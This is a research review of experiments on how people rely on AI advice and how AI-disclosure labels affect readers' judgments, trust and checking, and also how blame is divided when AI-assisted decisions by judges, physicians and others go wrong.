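In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured how often 223 dermatologists rejected correct advice from an AI or accepted wrong advice. Each dermatologist classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, then saw the AI's opinion and could change their answer. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in only 139 (10%). In 569 cases the dermatologist was right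 at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the correct answer in 82 (14%). The group therefore gained a net 57 correct answers in 5,352 decisions, or about 1%.

The physicians' overall reluctance to switch looks like algorithm aversion, and the 82 lost answers look like automation bias. A study would have found only the aversion if all its advice had been right, or only the bias if all of it had been wrong.

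The balance between these errors depends on the people and the system. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians deferred to the AI in 79% of their disagreements with it. Their final diagnosis was wrong in 16 of the 395 cases where they deferred and in 71 of the 104 where they did not. Most of their errors in these disagreements therefore came from rejecting the AI's advice, so a label that made them more suspicious of it could easily have done harm.

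An AI label is the same on every piece of advice from a system, so a physician can't use it to decide which pieces to follow. Knowing what evidence the AI used might help more, because the physician could see where it overlaps with their own. But Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, which the radiologists were also looking at, and the radiologists still treated its prediction as independent evidence.

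## Readers judging arguments labelled "with AI assistance"

Much of what people now read was drafted by a person and edited by a chatbot, or the reverse. Most experiments on labels compare only "AI" with "human", but Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, also tested labels for mixed authorship. They asked 505 people in the United States to judge the reasoning in comments on news stories. Readers who saw the label "written by human with AI assistance" were much more lenient towards bad reasoning than readers who saw no label. The label "written by AI" made little difference.

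### Thirty-two comments, half of them fallacious

Each participant rated the logic of 32 comments from 1 (not at all accurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Half of the comments contained a fallacy, an error in reasoning that can make a weak argument look convincing. In one fallacious comment, for example, the writer argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Spotting such flaws takes no outside knowledge. The researchers avoided politically charged stories and paired each story with a sound comment for some participants and a fallacious one for others.

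They randomly assigned people to five groups of about 100. Each of four groups saw one label on all 32 comments, and the fifth saw no label.

| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

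The gap between the two ratings measures how well readers told good arguments from bad ones, like sensitivity in signal detection theory. A label that only made readers more or less inclined to object would have moved both columns of ratings together. Ratings of sound comments hardly changed, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The two labels that put a human first made readers worse at telling the arguments apart, shrinking the gap by about 70% for "human" and 67% for "human with AI assistance".

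### The comparison with no label

The AI label probably did not make these readers noticeably better at finding faults. Comparing only the two labels would have suggested that disclosure helped, because the gap was three times as large with the AI label as with the human one. But readers with no label did at least as well as those with the AI label. They rated fallacious comments 0.13 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label's effect on these ratings, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.03 to +0.30.

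The result for "human with AI assistance" is more troubling for disclosure rules because that label was the only true one of the four. The comments came from a collection that people had written with AI's help. A rule requiring accurate disclosure would have added this label, and readers rated fallacies almost a full point higher with it than with no label.

Without a label, readers' trust in the commenter averaged 2.83 out of 5, about the same as with the AI label (2.93) and well below the human label (3.69). Evidently they didn't assume that a person had written the comments, or didn't find that reassuring. When the researchers asked everyone to rank the possible sources, 461 of the 505 put "no source disclosure" last, even though readers judged the arguments best in that condition.

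Readers also had no sense that a label was affecting their judgment. Their confidence in their ratings was about the same under every label, for both sound and fallacious comments. Only the unlabelled group was significantly less confident about fallacious comments, and the difference was small (3.82 against 3.93).

### Less checking or more charity

Nahar and colleagues think that readers took the mention of a human author as a sign of quality and examined the arguments less closely. This would explain why only the ratings of fallacious comments changed, since a reader who checks less will miss flaws but rate sound comments the same as before. If readers give 3.8 to any comment that seems fine and 2.0 to any comment in which they notice a fallacy, the averages would mean that readers who saw no label noticed 78% of the fallacies, and readers who saw "human with AI assistance" noticed 24%.

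The time people took offers some support. The two groups with human-led labels averaged 25 minutes and 5 seconds, and the other three averaged 28 minutes and 17 seconds, a difference of six seconds for each of the 32 comments. However, these averages are close to the median for the whole session (about 26 minutes), so they probably include the questionnaires at the end, one of which asked people to describe how they thought the comments were written. People who had been told that AI was involved, or told nothing, may have taken longer to answer that question. The researchers also combined the groups when reporting times, so the figures don't show whether the AI label slowed people down compared with no label.

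Readers may instead have noticed the fallacies and forgiven them. People often argue loosely in comment sections, and a reader may give a person credit for a sensible point badly made. The code reviewers who assumed that a human colleague had a reason for writing strange code were charitable in the same way. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking readers to mark the sentence where the reasoning fails, since readers who were only being charitable could still find it.

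### Reasons for caution

The participants were unusually alert to flaws, with or without a label, because they had received a brief introduction to fallacies and knew that the study concerned errors in reasoning. An AI label may therefore have added little. It might make more difference to someone scrolling through comments at home, who has had no such preparation. Professional reviewers are more like the participants, since their task is to find faults, and for them the harm from a reassuring label is probably the more relevant result.

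The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. Changing a few words in a label moved the ratings of fallacious comments by two-thirds as much as the fallacies themselves did among readers who saw no label. Labels usually have much smaller effects. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, which held among the 415 people who correctly remembered their label. But the result comes from one experiment with one collection of short comments, and other researchers should repeat it before anyone changes a labelling policy because of it.

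Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models, and the labels had almost no effect on the models' ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating for fallacious comments, for instance, stayed between 2.29 and 2.43 under all five conditions. If the human result holds up, an automated check could help where labels sway people. But the models also had weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated even the sound comments at only about 2.85.

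### What readers think "AI-assisted" means

Nahar's participants generally took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and AI polished the wording. They took "AI with human assistance" to mean that AI wrote the text and a person checked or guided it. This could explain why readers treated the first label like a human byline and the second like an AI one. But the distinction is subtle, and only 67% of the people who saw "AI with human assistance" could identify their label afterwards, compared with 86% or more for the other three labels.

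An earlier experiment found much less agreement about the phrase. Rae (2024), in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, showed 1,641 people three short texts of the same kind, such as news articles or jokes. A person had written all of them, but one carried only a human name, one a name "with AI assistance" and one the label "AI-generated". Participants then explained what they thought the labels meant. For "with AI assistance", 144 described a person supplying the idea and AI doing the writing, 111 described a person writing a draft and AI correcting it, and 74 thought AI had found or checked the facts for a human writer. Another 115 thought AI had written everything, even though the label included a person's name. (For "AI-generated", 592 people assumed that no human was involved.)

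These interpretations call for different checks. If AI corrected the grammar, a reader has little new to worry about. If it supplied the facts, the reader needs to check them, and if it turned an outline into an argument, the reader needs to check the reasoning too. A reader who guesses wrong may check the wrong thing or nothing at all. In 80% of the 40 comments about the accuracy of "AI-generated" content, people expected it to be more accurate, often because they thought of AI as a computer that doesn't make mistakes. *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later study of bylines in which readers also gave varied and often inaccurate accounts of what AI had done.

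Rae's labels had no significant effect on how trustworthy, original or well presented people found the texts. They slightly lowered ratings of the creator's qualifications, from 3.34 out of 5 when the label named a human to 3.26 for a human with AI assistance and 3.23 for AI. Only a third of participants noticed that the stated creator differed between the texts. Even if the whole effect came from that third, their ratings would have dropped by only about 0.3 points.

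Rae's texts contained no planted errors, so the experiment couldn't have detected readers becoming worse at finding flaws. Nahar's labels also made no difference to the ratings of sound comments. Rae's result therefore doesn't count strongly against Nahar's large effect, although the two seem to conflict.

### Percentages, softer words and longer labels

A label could state how much of a text came from AI. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from apology letters to news reports and rate the author. The researchers then told them that some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, was AI-generated or AI-edited, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. AI had produced all the texts, with light human correction. The higher the stated share, the more people's opinions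 of the author fell.

Readers often accepted a small AI contribution as reasonable help, but one participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter because AI had supposedly written or edited 10% of it. A percentage also doesn't show whether the author checked the text, which is what a careful reader most needs to know. One participant, told that a text was 80% AI, complained that it was "unclear whether the author has actually verified that information".

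Nakano and colleagues found that some people who learned that a text was 0% AI thought better of its author than they had before. These people evidently hadn't taken human authorship for granted, which fits how Nahar's readers behaved when they saw no label. The study measured only opinions of the author, so it doesn't show whether anyone read the text more or less critically.

The wording of the label also matters, at least to how much readers believe the text. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment by Merle, Schneider and Krueger, who showed people a short fashion story with one of three labels. Among the 415 people in the analysis, the story's credibility averaged 5.03 out of 7 when it was labelled "AI-influenced", 4.41 when labelled "AI-assisted" and 3.85 when labelled "AI-generated". The researchers had defined even "AI-generated"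 to include editing by a person.

Credibility in this experiment combined how believable, accurate and authentic the story seemed. Readers may reasonably call AI writing less authentic without doubting its facts, which could explain why the labels affected this sound story but not Nahar's sound comments. The story had no unlabelled version, so the experiment can't show whether "influenced" raised credibility or "generated" lowered it. Either way, a publisher that can choose its own wording has a reason to pick the mildest term.

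Writers may also disagree with readers about whether to disclose AI use at all. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that people taking a reader's perspective were more likely to consider disclosure necessary than people taking a writer's. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate intention, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. Voluntary labels may therefore be missing from some of the work that readers most want labelled.

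Only one of these experiments on wording measured checking directly. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) let people spend a token after each news article to see its source. Readers checked the source of 31% of articles without a label, 42% with a one-line label and 46% with a detailed label. The detailed label described what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

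This increase in checking could have come from the labels or from the order of the sessions. Everyone read the unlabelled articles first and believed that tokens were limited. People who save tokens for later will check more sources in the later sessions, whatever the labels. Eight of the 34 people in the analysis said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article, and only four mentioned the use of AI as a reason. Randomising the order of the sessions would show how much of the increase came from the labels.

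## Labels on news, science posts and political messages

Policymakers hope that labels on public content will make readers check it, but most experiments on these labels measure only what readers believe. If an experiment includes both true and false items, belief ratings can still hint at whether readers checked, because those who did should lose confidence mainly in the false ones.

### Headlines

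In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. Some were the original headlines, and others were versions ChatGPT had written for the same stories. One group saw no labels. In other groups, some or all of the AI-written headlines carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence", and in one, some human-written headlines carried it too.

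The label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI-written headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, with about the same drop for true and false headlines. People who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones, and the label left most of that gap in place. It made readers slightly less willing to believe any labelled headline without making them better at picking out the false ones.

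Ratings fell by a similar amount for human-written headlines that carried the label by mistake. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage. Its effect was still mild compared with that of labelling false headlines "False", which lowered ratings more than three times as much.

A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, tested why readers rated these headlines lower. Some participants saw the label without an explanation. Others first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated": AI had polished a journalist's text, written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or chosen the topic and written the whole article.

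Readers who got no definition gave labelled headlines almost the same ratings as readers who had been told that AI did everything. Readers who got either of the milder definitions gave higher ratings, which did not differ significantly from the ratings of unlabelled headlines. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless told otherwise. This may partly explain why readers in the experiment on wording found an "AI-assisted" story more credible than an "AI-generated" one.

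### Science posts

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) found a very different pattern when they asked 433 people in China to rate posts about food and health. GPT-4 had written all eight posts in the style of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that a government-backed fact-checking site had debunked. The survey software randomly showed each post with or without a red label reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

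The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by 0.71. Without labels, readers rated accurate posts 0.84 points higher than false ones. With labels, they rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant, so sensitivity had fallen to about zero. The criterion also shifted toward belief overall, because the label raised the credibility of false posts more than it lowered that of accurate ones.

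Surprisingly, a red warning made rumours more believable. Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts accurate posts that depend on good explanation. But accurate posts sound factual too, so the theory works only if readers apply the first stereotype mainly to false posts and the second mainly to accurate ones, which the experiment didn't test.

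The result also depends on four false posts. For readers with average attitudes to AI, the label raised the credibility of the two about food by about one point, so the increase must have been much smaller for the two about disease. Lin and Zhang checked whether some posts were more credible than others overall, but that doesn't show whether the label affected each one similarly. One or two unusual posts could therefore account for much of the reversal.

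Among people with more negative attitudes to AI, the label had a smaller effect on the false food posts but still raised their credibility by 0.69 points. It also lowered the credibility of the accurate posts more in this group. Lin and Zhang think that favourable attitudes to AI in China may explain why their results differ from Western ones. An experiment that used the same posts and labels in several countries could test this.

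### Political messages

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured whether people believed a message was accurate and, separately, whether it persuaded them. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then showed them an argument for it and asked again. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

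The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference, even though 92% of those who saw one accepted what it said about the author. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the shift in support by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the messages' effect. The labels didn't significantly change ratings of accuracy or willingness to share the message either.

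These figures suggest that the label left readers' criterion where it was, but they can't show whether it changed their sensitivity, because Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages and left no false claims to catch. A reader who checked every claim and found it sound would have been just as persuaded as one who checked nothing. The researchers also chose policies on which few people have firm views, and described the AI as an expert. A plain label on a misleading message about a familiar controversy might have a different effect.

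A larger British survey found that a label can lower an article's perceived accuracy without making it less persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. About half of them saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the report. These readers rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale, but were no less likely to support the policy. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. This may mean that labels lose some of their effect as the public gets used to the technology, although reading a short explanation is a poor substitute for experience.

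### Implied authenticity

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled content. Someone who sees "AI-generated" on a few images in a feed may assume that the platform has checked the rest and found them genuine. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from earlier work on fact-checking, in which warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe false headlines without warnings. The effect matters because platforms can't label everything. They often rely on users to declare AI images or on information stored in the file, which a screenshot doesn't keep.

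In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for the effect with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 posts, mostly about politics, and judged whether the event in the picture had really happened. Six pictures were authentic and six were generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

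Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled pictures by about 9 points on a 100-point scale (0.27 standard deviations). Pictures without a label scored about 2 points (0.057 standard deviations) higher than the same pictures did in the group that saw no labels. This gain was statistically significant for authentic pictures (2.4 points) but not for unlabelled AI pictures (1.1 points). The difference between the two gains was not significant, so it is unclear whether labels only help people recognise real photographs or also make unlabelled fakes seem more real.

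Some extra confidence in unlabelled pictures is reasonable. Half of the twelve pictures in the experiment involved AI, but once three of those carried labels, only three of the remaining nine did. A reader who knew this should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was authentic from 50% to 67%. The actual gain was only 2 points. However, a reader who can't tell the remaining fakes from real photographs will extend the same confidence to both.

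Labels reduce overall belief in AI pictures only if a platform labels enough of them. If belief falls by 9 points for each labelled picture and rises by 2 for each unlabelled one, the platform must label more than about 18% of AI pictures for overall belief to fall. This assumes the 2-point rise is constant, but it would probably grow as labels became more common, because readers would have more reason to trust unlabelled pictures.

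Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect in headlines and found none, but their results don't rule it out. In their second experiment, unlabelled headlines gained the equivalent of 0.8 points out of 100, and the confidence interval (−0.8 to 2.2) includes the German estimate. They had also told all participants, including the group that saw no labels, that any AI-generated headline would be labelled. That group therefore had just as much reason to assume that humans wrote the unlabelled headlines, which would have hidden the effect.

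The effect can do more damage when the picture is genuine and the claim attached to it is false. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge claims in social media posts. Some claims were true and some false, and each came with either an AI-generated or a human-made image. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. Compared with the group without labels, the two groups that saw them changed their judgments as follows:

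| Image | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | Believed less | Believed less |
| Human-made | No clear change | Believed more |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. The study found neither of the results that the researchers had said in advance they would expect if labels made people think harder. If labels put readers on alert generally, judgments of every kind of post should have improved. If labels made readers examine only the labelled posts, judgments of claims with AI images should have improved, whether the claims were true or false.

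Sensitivity fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. With labels, people became more suspicious of claims with AI images and less suspicious of false claims with human-made images. These shifts largely cancelled out, so the overall response criterion didn't change significantly.

The benefit was modest even where labels worked as intended. People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't.

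### Attention and learning

If labels make people think harder, they might also affect how people look at the content and how much they learn from it. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people as they looked at 240 faces, half real and half AI-generated. The faces appeared with the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label, and some of the labels were false.

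When an AI-generated face carried a label, people made about 4% more fixations on it, and each fixation was about 5% shorter. Total viewing time hardly changed, but it had little room to change because every face stayed on the screen for exactly four seconds. This doesn't conflict with the finding that programmers looked for longer at code labelled as AI-written, because they had up to ten minutes and could choose how to divide their time.

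Some of the extra fixations may have been on the label, which sat in a corner of the picture, inside the area where the researchers counted fixations. Reading it would add a fixation or two and leave less time for the face. That can't be the whole explanation, because labels on real faces produced almost no increase in fixations. But the real and AI-generated faces came from different collections and the pictures differed in size, which could also have affected how people looked at them.

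The brain recordings, made by electroencephalography (EEG), are less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. An early signal, which researchers associate with noticing something unexpected, tended to be stronger when a label was present. A later signal, associated with revising a judgment, tended to be stronger when the label was false. The 95% intervals for both effects include zero. The second effect is also plausible only if people could sense that a label was false. They may have been able to, because Mitrevska and colleagues had used an earlier study to select AI-generated faces that people reliably recognised as artificial. Viewers would be less likely to notice a false label if the faces were more convincing.

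Labels may also lead people to take in less. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. One group saw a statement that AI had generated the messages, another that AI had edited them, and a third that AI had played no part. A fourth group saw nothing about AI, and a fifth learned only afterwards that the CDC had supposedly used AI without disclosing it. Each message came with two questions about facts shown in the image.

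People who saw an AI disclosure with the messages retained slightly less information, a loss of roughly a quarter of one question out of eight. The paper reports that they retained 17% less, which overstates the loss because 17% is the drop in the odds of answering a question correctly, as estimated by a statistical model. Participants answered 79% of the questions correctly on average, and lowering the odds by 17% from there gives about 76%.

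Even a small loss counts against the idea that labels make people read more carefully. Long and colleagues doubt that the badge that came with the disclosure distracted people, because a similar badge denying AI use didn't reduce learning. Readers may have decided that an AI's message deserved less attention. The messages were real CDC material and, as far as the researchers knew, made by humans, so readers gained nothing by learning less from them.

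Disclosure also lowered the messages' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between "edited" and "generated". Disclosure at the start had almost no effect on how trustworthy people rated the CDC, but the group that learned only afterwards that AI had been used rated it about half a point lower.

### Clicks and other signs of checking

The experiments on headlines, science posts, policy arguments and images all measured people's judgments, but none recorded whether anyone looked something up. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) did ask about people's intentions in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, each participant saw one misleading AI image from social media, with or without a label, and said how likely they were to take various actions, including seeking more information.

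The "AI-generated" label reduced belief in what the image seemed to show by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment. Participants' stated likelihood of seeking more information fell by only 0.03 and 0.02 standard deviations in the two experiments, and the confidence intervals make a rise of more than 0.08 unlikely. Labels such as "Manipulated" and "False" did lower this likelihood in the first experiment. Someone who learns that a picture is fake may see no reason to investigate, which suggests that people use labels as a substitute for checking.

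Similarly, the British readers of the article on basic income were less interested in learning more about the policy if they saw the AI label. This is only indirect evidence that the label discourages checking, because a reader can lose interest in a subject and still want to verify a particular claim.

Long and colleagues measured behaviour by placing an information link after each health message and counting clicks. They found no significant difference between people who had seen an AI disclosure and those who had not. However, participants clicked on only about 8% of their opportunities, which made the result so imprecise that disclosure could have halved or doubled the odds of a click. A click may also show interest in melanoma more than doubt about the message.

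Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, measured a different behaviour, whether people wanted a news outlet's newsletter. They showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image, and with or without a credit or label. Average demand changed little, probably in part because many people didn't notice where the picture came from. Participants remembered its origin poorly afterwards, and many thought even the real photograph was synthetic.

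People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when it was a real photograph. The researchers randomised the pictures and labels but not these beliefs, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI.

Aral (2025) found that people with more trust in generative AI clicked more and spent less time evaluating its search results. If trust causes this behaviour, a label that reduces trust might make readers spend longer evaluating what they read. But cautious people may both trust AI less and check more by habit, in which case a label that lowered other people's trust wouldn't make those people more careful.

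## Who is blamed when AI-assisted work is wrong

A label can change whom people blame when an error gets through, even if it doesn't make anyone check more carefully. The idea that disclosure "shifts blame" combines three separate claims: observers such as customers or jurors blame a person less if an AI was involved, the reviewer who approved the work feels less responsible for it, and people who disclose their use of AI take less care because they have warned the reader.

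Observers mostly do not blame people less for mistakes when AI helped with the work. Reviewers seem to feel less responsible when an AI leaves them no real choice, but there is little sign that they feel less responsible in other cases. The evidence that disclosure makes people careless comes from research on conflicts of interest, and only part of it applies to AI.

### Loan officers and judges

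In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people to imagine a two-member team that processed bank loans. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. The story didn't show which member had caused it. The main character was always a human employee, and the other member was either a human colleague or an AI system. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two, where 100 meant the main character was fully responsible. In some versions, participants imagined being that employee.

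| Experiment | Whose responsibility | Paired with a colleague | Paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Participant's own | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another employee's | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 (296 people) | Participant's own | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| 4 | Participant's own | 45.3 | 55.6 |

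On average, people gave the employee about 10 points more responsibility when the other team member was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In the second experiment, the AI raised the employee's share by 12.2 points, and participants' ratings of each member's autonomy accounted for 5.3 of those points. Their ratings of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect. As with the Greek teachers' ratings of the grader, the researchers did not randomise these opinions, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

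The result is hard to apply to disclosure because the slider divided responsibility between only two parties, so any responsibility that participants took away from the AI went to the employee. A score of 64 also leaves 36 points with the AI, whereas an employee working alone would have had no one to share responsibility with. The AI may therefore have relieved the employee of some blame, though less than a colleague would have. The experiments compared help from an AI with help from a colleague, but a disclosure rule usually reveals that someone who might have worked alone had help from an AI. The experiments were also not preregistered, and participants disagreed far more about how to divide responsibility with an AI than with a colleague.

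Legal scholars have worried that a judge who follows an algorithm can pass the blame for a mistake on to it, while one who overrules it will face extra blame, which would give judges a reason to follow advice they doubt. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this with a story in which a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend probation and the judge agrees, or they recommend prison and the judge disagrees.

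In a study of 2,765 Americans, participants blamed the judge about nine points more on a 100-point scale when the judge had agreed with the algorithm than when the judge had decided alone, and about six points more when the judge had overruled it. The difference between agreeing and overruling was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between advice from the algorithm and advice from the probation officer. In a second study of 1,423 people, neither increase was significant.

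Participants rated each party separately, and they blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. A scale that divides blame between the two, like the one in the lending experiments, would have hidden this, because assigning more blame to one party means assigning less to the other.

The second study also suggests why following advice did not protect the judge from blame. Participants who felt that a judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on their own judgment assigned more blame. "They hold the office," one wrote. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this attitude explains about 66% of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm, but they warn that the estimate is not very robust. The overall effect in that study was also not significant.

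Judges may still expect less blame for following an algorithm's advice, even though the public doesn't blame them less. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on Kentucky bail decisions, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if the decision went wrong. If so, even a false belief that blame will shift can change how officials decide.

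### Physicians in front of a jury

In medicine, agreeing with an AI seems to offer some protection from blame, at least compared with overruling it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Participants read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version of the story. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, a question that jurors face in malpractice cases.

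In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
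|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the original experiment, the AI's agreement raised the physician's rating more than following normal practice did. Agreement raised it by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68.

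Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among US adults, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. They call this a replication, which is fair for the pattern but not for the effect's size. Attitudes to medical AI may have changed between the two surveys, or the samples may have differed in some other way. Agreement made an average difference of about 0.5 points among German physicians and 0.2 among German adults.

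A physician's incentive after receiving the AI's advice depends on what the AI recommends. If it recommends the standard dose, accepting the advice looks clearly more reasonable than rejecting it, since both the AI and normal practice support that dose. If it recommends a nonstandard dose, the advice conflicts with normal practice. Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting such advice in any of their groups.

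A physician who suspects that routine AI advice is wrong for a particular patient will look less reasonable for overruling it if the patient is then harmed. This could discourage the oversight that human review is supposed to provide. Tobia and colleagues point out that a confident physician should still overrule bad advice, because doing so makes harm less likely. The incentive to follow the advice is therefore most worrying when the physician has doubts but isn't sure.

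Hindsight may explain some of the result. Because the patient always came to harm, participants who read that the physician had rejected the AI's advice could easily conclude that the AI had been right. The experiments also can't show whether using AI raises or lowers a physician's liability overall, because they included no physician who worked without it. They can't show whether any second opinion would have given the same protection either, since no physician got the same advice from a colleague. Real jurors would also hear from expert witnesses on both sides.

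Following an AI's advice protected physicians but not judges. The studies asked different questions, and someone can think a decision was reasonable but still blame the person who made it. People may also see consulting an approved medical tool as part of a physician's job but expect a judge to decide personally. If so, how much using AI protects someone from blame will depend on whether the public expects them to do the work alone.

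### Blame that the AI cannot bear

Some people blame the AI, but under current US law an AI system can't be at fault or pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who is blamed instead. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set that included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an accidental loss of data. Participants first divided fault among the AI, the company that deployed it, the person who used it and the victim. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three.

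In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. When they had to reassign that fault, some of it moved to the victim or the user, rather than all of it going to the company that deployed the system, in 27% to 73% of cases. The range is wide because the movement can be calculated in several ways. For example, suppose a juror assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 20% to the user and 20% to the AI, then splits the AI's share in proportion to the other two. The user's share rises to 25%, but the juror still thinks the company is three times as much at fault as the user.

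The researchers call this "blame leakage" and connect it to Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs too much of the responsibility for a machine's failure. But the study had no comparison group that divided fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may only be second thoughts.

Even a small shift of blame to victims can matter a great deal to them. A victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury loses $1,000 of the compensation under one American doctrine and all of it under a stricter one. Nguyen and colleagues found that explaining such rules to participants rarely changed how they divided the fault.

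### How responsible the reviewer feels

Reviewers might check less if they think the AI will share the responsibility. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) measured how responsible people felt in a simulated oversight task. The 274 participants watched ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

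The remaining options always included a safe one, except in the last video, where every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were. Those with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with all six.

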